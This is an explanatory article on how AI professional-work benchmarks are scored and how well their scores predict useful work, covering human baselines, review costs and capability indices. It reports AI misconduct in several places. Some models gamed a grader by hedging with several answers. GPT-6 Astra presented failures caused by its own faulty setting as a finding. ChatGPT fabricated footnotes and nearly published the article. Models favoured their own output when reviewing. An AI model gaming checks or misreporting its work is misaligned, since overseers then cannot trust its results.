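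Lack of knowledge seems to be a bigger obstacle than clumsy use of software, at least for older models. Sun and colleagues classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 on Agents' Last Exam and traced about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach.

### One deliverable, several scores

Suppose a company asks a model for a market report and lists ten criteria for it. The model's report meets nine of them but uses last year's exchange rate in one table. Its score depends on the marking rule:

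| Marking rule | Score for the report | Where testers use a rule of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 90% | Agents' Last Exam, partial-credit score |
| Every criterion required | 0% | Agents' Last Exam, pass rate |
| At least 95% of criteria required | 0% | DAYJOB: Tax |
| Comparison with another model's report | A win, if the other report is worse | GDPval-AA |
| Comparison with a professional's report | A success, if graders think it is at least as good | Remote Labor Index |

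Many tasks in Agents' Last Exam also have a "gate", a condition the work must meet to earn any credit. In the cutting-machine tasks, a program that makes the tool collide with anything scores 0, however accurately it would have shaped the part. In the invented report, a wrong exchange rate would lose ten points if the rate were an ordinary criterion, and all the points if it were a gate.

The gap between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking can be large even for good work. If a model meets each of ten criteria with the same probability, and the criteria are independent, the expected results are:

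| Chance of meeting each criterion | Average partial-credit score | Share of deliverables that meet all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A five-point difference between two models under partial credit can therefore become a 25-point difference in pass rates. Mistakes on real tasks tend to cluster, which makes the effect smaller but still easy to see. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three models on 615 questions from business school cases and marked the same answers both ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, scored 88.4% with partial credit and 49.6% when an answer had to meet every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the worst, scored 81.6% and 32.0%, so the gap between them grew from 6.8 points to 17.6.

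Longer lists of criteria make all-or-nothing marking harsher. *ShellBench* describes MKA, a set with 14,284 criteria for 200 tasks, or about 71 per task. A model that met each criterion 99% of the time would meet all 71 on only about half of the tasks. DAYJOB's 95% threshold allows a few misses on long lists, but none on assignments with fewer than 20 criteria.

Partial credit suits an employer who wants a draft that someone will correct, since a report with one wrong table may still save hours of work. It can be badly misleading for a tax return, where one wrong figure may mean a penalty. All-or-nothing marking can understate the quality of an answer. Patel and colleagues call it a conservative measure, because many instructors would accept an answer to an open-ended question that misses a point or two.

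Comparisons don't require a list of criteria, but they can rank models differently than scoring against criteria does, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase.

**Hedged answers.** A rubric can also reward behaviour that no client would want. The original APEX-Agents grader checked only whether the right information appeared in the answer. Some models learned to score higher by giving several answers, for instance one valuation based on the median and another based on the mean. Bennett and colleagues noticed this in July 2026 and call it "scattergunning". In version 1.1, a hedged answer gets zero on the affected criterion, and the instructions warn models about this. Despite the warning, some older models lost more than 20% of their score.

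The new grader wrongly fails 8.0% of criteria that an answer meets, up from 5.3% for a simpler grader. The hand-marked sample had about four criteria per answer. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time, and four perfect answers would all pass only 26% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 56.3% of tasks, so the errors can't be that evenly spread. They probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, but a perfect model might still score well below 100%.

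The Center for AI Safety built an automated grader for RLI that opens the files in the proper software and judges whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the grader to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on two new ones. The automated grader scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human graders scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did. But a table that mixed the two methods would show Opus 4.8 ahead of Fable 5, whose 15.8% came from human graders.

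One GPT-5.5 deliverable shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D model to notice the flaws, and current agents are weak at operating 3D modeling software.

### From below 25% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam

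*‘Far from human level’: AI models score below 25% on job tasks* (The College Fix, July 2026) reported the results of Agents' Last Exam. Two months later, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on the same benchmark. These scores alone don't show that models more than doubled their ability to do professional work over the summer.

Most of the difference comes from the scoring rule. The July figure is a pass rate, the share of tasks that earned full credit. In the paper by Sun and colleagues, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, scores 24.0%. OpenAI doesn't name its rule, but it almost certainly reported partial credit. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard gives Astra a pass rate of 34.2% and a partial-credit score of 59.3%. The partial-credit scores for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.6%) and Claude Fable 5 (48.7%) also match OpenAI's table exactly.

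The rise of 35.3 points breaks down like this:

| Change | Result | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in the paper, pass rate | 24.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 on the archived leaderboard, pass rate | 26.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-5.5, pass rate | 34.2% | 7.6 |
| Partial credit instead of full passes | 59.3% | 25.1 |

Astra's pass rate was only 52.2% on the easiest of the benchmark's three tiers, so an easier selection of tasks can't explain OpenAI's figure. The harness is not a good explanation either, since GPT-5.5's pass rate in the paper ranged from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses.

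Astra improved on earlier models, with a pass rate about 8 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Both published numbers are legitimate, but subtracting one from the other is a mistake because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is closer to the share of the work that Astra got right, while the July figure is the share of tasks that needed no correction.

Claims about this benchmark should state the version as well as the scoring rule. On v1.1, Astra's pass rate is 42.6% and its partial-credit score is 73.1%, both well above its results on the first version. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate hardly changed, at 30.3%, and its partial-credit score fell to 48.4%. Astra's lead over Sol in partial credit therefore grew from 5.7 points to 24.7, although both models came out before either table did.

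The hardest tier has also changed since the launch in June, when Snorkel AI reported an average pass rate of 2.6% on it. The October version of the paper puts the average below 1%. Claude Opus 5.5 had since reached 15.8% on the archived leaderboard.

### Occupations without a test

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows how much work these sets leave out. Mercor had a language model match each prompt in 29 benchmarks to the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, a method from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

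By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have any covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
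| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Doctors, nurses and other health practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Physical work accounts for much of the gap. Ten job families, including construction, food preparation and transport, contain 382 occupations, of which only 15 have a covered task. Mercor selected benchmarks in which an agent works on a computer, and these can't test physical tasks such as bricklaying.

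Coverage is also uneven in office work. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with a large total wage bill, even when AI was equally relevant to other occupations. For example, many benchmarks test lawyers' work, but almost none test the work of legal secretaries or court clerks. Benchmark makers have good commercial reasons to start with large, well-paid professions, but this leaves little evidence about the many smaller, middle-income occupations that AI might affect just as much.

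Tasks that involve working with other people are hard to include in the benchmark, even when the occupation is law. O*NET's list for lawyers includes supervising legal assistants and presenting evidence in court, neither of which produces a file that a program can compare with a reference answer. Sun and colleagues reject any proposed task that can be marked only by asking a model whether the result looks right. This rule makes their scores more reliable, but it tilts the benchmark towards work with checkable results.

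Mercor left out saturated benchmarks, limited the number for each job family, and acknowledges that its list of 29 is incomplete, so its map probably understates coverage. But the map could also overstate coverage, because five prompts is a low threshold, as the single-occupation results in GDPval show. The estimate of working hours also depends on a language model's estimates of how long people spend on each task.

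A more direct way to fill the gaps is to write test tasks from the O*NET list. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this for more than 6,000 tasks and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Their tasks are text-based and were chosen because a language model could help with them, so they cover a wider range of office work but don't test the physical and personal parts of jobs.

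### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

None of the scores in these tables measures how well a person would do on the same tasks. RLI comes closest because it uses a professional's work as its standard, but a second freelancer would probably fail to meet that standard on some projects. The human score on RLI is therefore likely to be below 100%, and the chart does not include it.

To measure human performance in accounting, Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its APEX-Accounting benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each task was part of a month-end close, when a company settles its books for the month. The accountants had to search the company's files, find the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

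The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual results from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. It finished each in under 10 minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor had planned to study how much AI helps accountants, but with the model already at 100%, there was no room to measure an improvement.

The gap between Opus 5 and the accountants' average is too large to be luck. Models improved quickly on these tasks. GPT-4o scored close to 0%, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. But four tasks are a very small sample of accounting, so Opus 5's twenty perfect attempts are good evidence that it can do these four reliably and much weaker evidence that it can do other accounting tasks.

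The design also favours a model in several ways. The benchmark's tasks were originally written to make models fail. They hide small requirements in the files, and errors build on each other, so one overlooked number could ruin most of a result. Models have since become very good at this kind of careful reading. The accountants were new to the company, with no colleagues to ask and no memory of last month's accounts. Accountants in their own jobs have both. The study also did not test dealing with clients or deciding which questions to ask, which are part of the job.

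A score of 37% therefore doesn't mean that accountants get most of their work wrong. The task authors expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. Barton calls the participants junior, but they averaged about five and a half years of experience, so readers could reasonably place them between junior and mid-level. Either way, the score is roughly what the task authors predicted.

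Barton also reports that Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each criterion it met and the accountants cost $10.35, a ratio of 49 to 1. The ratio is partly due to the accountants' low scores, which spread the cost of each attempt over fewer met criteria. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, 18 times as much as the model. The comparison leaves out the time a company would spend checking the model's work.

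None of the accountants' results reached 95%, so all of them would have failed under DAYJOB's rule. The 10.8% pass rate of Surge AI's best model on its tax assignments could therefore mean that models are far below professionals, but it could equally be a level that few tax advisers would reach alone, on unfamiliar files and with the same strict marking. Luck could also easily account for the order of DAYJOB's top three scores, which fit 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250 attempts.

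Barton also argues that frontier benchmarks are shifting from testing AI on work that people already do to testing it on work that used to be impossible or too expensive. Some tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. Barton compares this with cars, which are valuable because they go faster than anyone can run. This is a fair reason to test what models newly make possible, but an employer deciding whether to give a model an accountant's work still needs to know how well accountants do it, preferably with their usual colleagues, software and knowledge of the company.

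## From a task score to work an employer would accept

Mercor's cost comparison left out checking the model's work, which is only one of the extra costs of using a model. People also have to collect the files and explain what the client wants before the model starts, repair or redo the bad parts afterwards, and answer for any mistakes that get through.

### Try once, then fix it

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated part of this cost for GDPval. They imagine a professional who gives a task to a model, reviews what comes back and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. The expected time is:

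expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the review takes, H is the time the professional needs without help, and w is the model's win rate. The professional spends M + R on every task. The model's work falls short on a share 1 − w of tasks, and the professional then spends a further H doing the task unaided. The expected time per task is therefore M + R + (1 − w)H, and dividing H by this gives the gain in speed.

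For GPT-5 in 2025, H averaged 404 minutes, according to the experts who wrote the tasks. R averaged 109 minutes, which is how long graders took over a task the first time they saw it. The model needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

404 / 360 ≈ 1.12

The professional therefore saves about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Dividing 404 by 4.5 gives 90, which the paper calls the naive ratio because it ignores both quality and review. The same calculation for OpenAI's earlier models gives these results:

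| Model | Win rate | Naive speed ratio | Gain after review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 |

GPT-4o has the best naive ratio of the four models, but it is the only one that leaves the professional slower than working alone. A model saves time only if the win rate times the professional's own time (w × H) is larger than the model's time plus the review time (M + R). With M + R at 113.5 minutes and H at 404 minutes, the break-even win rate is about 28%. At a win rate of 80%, the expected time would be 194 minutes, a speedup of about 2.1 times.

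Even a model that won every time would bring a gain of only 3.6, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes on each review. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the gain would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14.

The result is more sensitive to H. If H is the appendix's mean of 9.5 hours instead of 404 minutes, GPT-5's gain is 1.24 and the break-even win rate is 20%. The paper defines w as the share of outright wins, but 39.0% is so close to GPT-5's published share of wins and ties that w probably includes ties.

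A professional can also ask the model to try again before giving up. With unlimited attempts, the paper puts GPT-5's speed-up at 1.39, assuming that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the rest, a second attempt would bring no extra successes and the expected time would rise to 429 minutes, which is slower than working without the model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that retrying could also work better than assumed, because the professional would correct the request after a failure and get quicker at reviewing. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the model failed because the request was unclear or because the task was beyond it.

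### Losing a comparison and being unusable

The formula underestimates the gain because it counts every lost comparison as work that the professional must redo. By the experts' severity ratings, only about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If the professional redid only those, the expected time would be about 185 minutes and the gain 2.2.

That figure better suits an employer who wants an adequate draft of an internal memo. An employer whose clients pay for the best available work might well reject a deliverable that an expert calls "acceptable but subpar", so 1.12 is the more relevant figure for them.

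Most people would also try to repair a faulty report before discarding it. If a repair takes a fraction f of the time for the whole task, the last term becomes (1 − w) × f × H. If f is one half, GPT-5's expected time is about 237 minutes, a gain of 1.7.

However, correcting a model's work can take longer than starting again. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that Ho had already written for the organisation's newsletter. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions the article was about. Ho sent back about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs, but so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch.

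Review time depends on the kind of fault the reviewer is looking for. Scale AI analysed hundreds of failed submissions to the Remote Labor Index when the test came out in 2025. In 35.7% of them, the deliverable was incomplete or malformed, such as a video that stopped early or an empty folder. A reviewer can spot an empty folder in seconds. In 45.6%, the work wasn't up to a professional standard, and seeing that takes professional training.

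The best agent in that first test, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the roughly $140,000 that clients had paid for all of them. The projects it completed were cheaper than average, so the share of money clients would have saved was smaller than the share of projects completed.

### Errors that get through

The formula also treats review as reliable. A grader who takes 109 minutes to choose the better of two deliverables can compare the model's work with a professional's. A manager usually has no professional version to compare against, and has to find every serious error, not just decide which version is better overall. Reliable checking may therefore take much longer than 109 minutes, although a manager who knows the client may be quicker than someone who doesn't.

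By Patwardhan and colleagues' figures, using GPT-5 reduces the average cost of a task from $361 to about $307, but they acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 1.8% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If reviewers miss half of these, about one deliverable in 110 goes out with a catastrophic error. The $54 saving disappears if such an error costs more than about $5,900 on average. A wrong slide in an internal presentation will rarely cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud easily could.

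Only the model's extra errors should count against it, since professionals make expensive mistakes too, but the paper doesn't give a rate for theirs. It also leaves out the time employers already spend reviewing people's work. If a supervisor also spends 109 minutes reviewing the professional's version, that version takes 513 minutes in total, compared with 426 using GPT-5, and GPT-5's gain rises to 1.20.

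The formula leaves out the time it takes to write GDPval's detailed requests. GPT-5's advantage was 44 minutes, so a professional who spent that long finding the right files and explaining the background would have saved no time. A shorter request would take less time to write but would also lower w. Over a series of similar tasks, the writing time per task falls because the professional can reuse the same explanation.

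### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to include the missing steps by testing models on jobs that its own staff do, starting with Ho's three tasks in February 2026. Besides the article, Ho asked for a copy of an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty settings. Claude Code built a working site, but its forecasts differed widely from the original's. The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of the sites and then made up the footnotes.

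None of the results was good enough to use. However, all the models are now old, and Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, so a more patient user might have got better results.

The October 2026 test was larger. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no help.

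*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded the models' work by the criteria it uses for its staff, where 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision.

That 65% is the average share of criteria met, so it should not be used as w in the formula. The term w is the share of deliverables that someone would accept, which was zero in this test. With w at zero and GDPval's times for the other terms, a professional who redid everything would need 517 minutes for a job that takes 404 without a model. Using the model would save time only if repairing its work took less than about 72% of the time needed to do the job from scratch.

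The difficulty of fixing a model's work depends on which criteria it missed. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Raising the limit is easy, but a reader of the finished report might never suspect that the main finding came from a faulty setting. By contrast, anyone could see that Fable 5.1 had crammed too much into a graphic it designed, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow.

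Models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on judging which experiment would be informative or what a result meant. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing the work alone, because the criteria they already meet may be the easy ones.

In November, Epoch tested six recent models, including two that OpenAI and Anthropic had just released. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". In Epoch's test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index.

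Models came closer to people in one area, where two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to cut R by having a model do the review.

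If Epoch used the same tasks and criteria in both rounds, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's did not change. But the set has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and Fable 5.2's lead over Astra would be barely distinguishable from chance.

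The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but the remaining tasks will always make models look less useful to the employer than they are.

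The standard may also be hard on models because revision is a normal part of the work for people too. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on a draft. A fair human baseline would be a new employee's score after one attempt with no feedback, which would probably be below 100%. Epoch is a single research organisation with its own house style, and it both set the standard and judged the results, so its scores are a poor guide to how a model would do at an insurance company. An insurance company could still use the method, since any employer can collect a dozen recent jobs and mark a model's attempts the way it marks its staff's.

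### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Open-source software offers a criterion for acceptable work that doesn't depend on one employer's taste, which is whether a project's maintainers merge a proposed change into the main version. They may reject a change that passes the tests because it is badly written or breaks something else.

METR checked test scores against this criterion in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified looked at 296 changes written by AI agents and said whether they would merge them. They also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

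The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the 47 human changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rates were about 24 points below the automated test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without this human baseline, the gap would have looked wider, and part of it would have reflected only how strict and inconsistent maintainers are.

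The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the maintainers comment on it, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what the models could do. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the size of the gap may be different for current models.

A rejected change can still be useful. In a smaller METR study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, and none of its changes was ready to merge. But METR estimated that the changes that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced programmer would have taken for the whole task. That is far below the 72% at which repair stops being worthwhile in the GDPval example. The model could therefore have saved a programmer a good deal of time on those tasks, despite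 its acceptance rate of zero.

### Trials of people working with AI

A controlled trial can directly measure how much time AI saves, without separate estimates of review and repair time. Researchers randomly choose the tasks on which people may use AI, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take.

In early 2025, METR timed 16 experienced open-source programmers on 246 tasks from projects they already knew well, some done with AI and some without. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. That is a speedup of 0.84 on the scale used for GDPval, where 1 means no change. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. An employer who asks staff how much time a model saves them may therefore get a badly wrong answer.

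The programmers were working on large projects with high standards, and they had a great deal of knowledge about those projects that the model lacked. That makes H small compared with R, and the formula predicts the least benefit in that case. The trial would therefore be weak evidence about a beginner, or about someone working on unfamiliar code.

METR's follow-up, which started later in 2025, suggested a speedup instead. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would presumably have helped a lot with those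 tasks, so leaving them out lowers the estimate. Trials like this get harder to run as people come to rely on models, because fewer people will agree to work without one.

A trial outside programming shows how much the result depends on the task. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that graders rated over 40% higher in quality than those of consultants without it. On a business problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

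GPT-4 is long out of date, but the second result is still relevant to the review term. Many of the trained professionals accepted a wrong answer even though they could check the model's reasoning against the case material. Better models make fewer such errors, but reviewers who rarely find a mistake may check less carefully, so they could be more likely to miss the errors that remain.

### The parts of a job that produce no deliverable

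A trial of single tasks still doesn't measure a whole job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, but points out that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. A property manager, for example, also walks round the building. Improving w on written deliverables saves no time on work away from the computer. If that work takes up 60% of the week and a model doubles the speed of the other 40%, the whole week's work goes only 1.25 times as fast.

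Responsibility is another part of the job that a task score doesn't measure. While ChatGPT was moving Ho's article, the cursor came to rest over the button that would have published it, with garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. The article wasn't published, and Ho was able to step in. Someone had to be watching because publishing would have been hard to undo and Epoch's reputation was at stake. An employer can reduce the need for this supervision by having the model prepare the work and a person take the final step, but that person has to know enough about the contents to take responsibility for them.

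The mix of tasks in a job also changes once models can do some of them. Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, which its staff have mostly prepared for by writing questions in advance. If a model became better at writing them, the staff would put more effort into listening to the guest and asking good follow-up questions. Ho expects such shifts to go on for some time, and thinks that people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do it will usually expect the job to disappear sooner than it will.

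## Whether many scores add up to general capability

No developer can test a model on every task in every job, so a single number for its overall ability would be very useful. A general index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. That number may reflect an ability that applies to any new task, or it may only summarise the model's results on those benchmarks. Readers need to know how the index works and why scores on different tests rise together to tell which is true.

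### An index that estimates how hard each test is

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have scores on all of them, and a plain average would make a model look weak just because its scores came from harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of the five researchers work there. The formula is:

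expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a steep slope, the expected score rises quickly as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
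|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The index estimates capability from benchmark scores. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. On its own, the WeirdML score implies an ECI of 150, and the ARC-AGI score implies 145. Choosing the value with the smallest squared errors, as Ho and colleagues did, gives about 145.6. This is much closer to 145 because a small change in capability changes the expected ARC-AGI score a lot, so that score gives a more precise estimate.

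Ho and colleagues fitted all the models and benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as enough other models were scored on both benchmarks to show which is harder.

The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 in the original paper, but for the published index Epoch fixes it at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But that depends on the choice of curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

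A single ECI value also corresponds to very different scores on different tests. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of about 142, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

### An index that averages the scores

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and takes a weighted average. Artificial Analysis lists nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, in four categories that each count for a quarter:

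| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench Science 15%, CritPt (hard questions) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka, who writes about language models, gives the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. The 40.6 for knowledge work doesn't by itself show that the model is best at knowledge work, because the science tests may be harder. Checking that would require other models' category scores.

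AA-Briefcase produces a rating, so Artificial Analysis converts it to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,800 becomes 65%. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index.

Artificial Analysis chose these weights, whereas Epoch's fit determines how much each score counts. Epoch's method still involves judgement in choosing the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions.

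### Why scores from different versions don't compare

VentureBeat reported that top models scored 73 on one version of the Intelligence Index and 50 or below on the next, version 4.0. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had introduced harder tests, not because the models had become less capable.

Replacing even one test can noticeably change a model's index score. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPQA Diamond a weight of 6% in version 4.1 of its index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it and added GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 33.2% on GDP.pdf. If GDP.pdf had taken over the 6% weight, Astra's index score would have fallen by 3.8 points, almost as much as its 4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis replaced two more tests, which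 had carried 30% of the weight in version 4.1.

Changes in grading have a smaller effect. Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 with 60 points in June, and Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 in August. But Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders between the two versions and reported that this raised scores slightly, so part of the three-point difference may come from the new graders.

A model's ECI score can also change even if nobody has retested the model, because Epoch refits all the values together when it adds results. A fair comparison of two models needs scores from the same version of the index, calculated on the same date.

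### The case for a general reading

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

An index also predicts results that didn't go into it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons for software tasks. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.85), while the median for single benchmarks was 62%.

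The exact choice of benchmarks also seems to matter little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the ECI and an index based on a different set of tests have a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

One explanation is that models have a general ability, and a model with more of it does better on almost everything. If so, a higher index score is a reason to expect better results on future tests and on work that no test covers.

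### How factor analysis works

Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results more than a century ago. They developed factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few unobserved quantities called factors. With one factor, the formula is:

score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

The scores are standardised, so every test has the same average and spread. The factor is a number for each model. A test's loading is a number that shows how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and the remainder covers luck and any skills that only that test requires.

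If a single general factor explains why test scores correlate, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If several coding tests correlate with each other more than their loadings predict, the analyst can add a second factor for coding.

Common variance is the variance that tests share through the factors. Each factor's share of it is the sum of that factor's squared loadings divided by the sum of the squared loadings for all the factors.

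A factor is a pattern in the scores and may have many causes. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, shoe size and vocabulary rise together, so one factor would explain most of the differences between the children. That factor mostly reflects age rather than a shared ability.

### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied factor analysis to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Excluding sparsely tested models and benchmarks left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

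Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic because they imitate paid or multistep work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests in which an agent uses tools to serve customers, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight covered science, general knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis:

| Hypothesis | Result |
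|---|---|
| The first factor holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, so it passed |
| The first factor tracks release date, with an R² of at least 0.30 | 0.505, so it passed |
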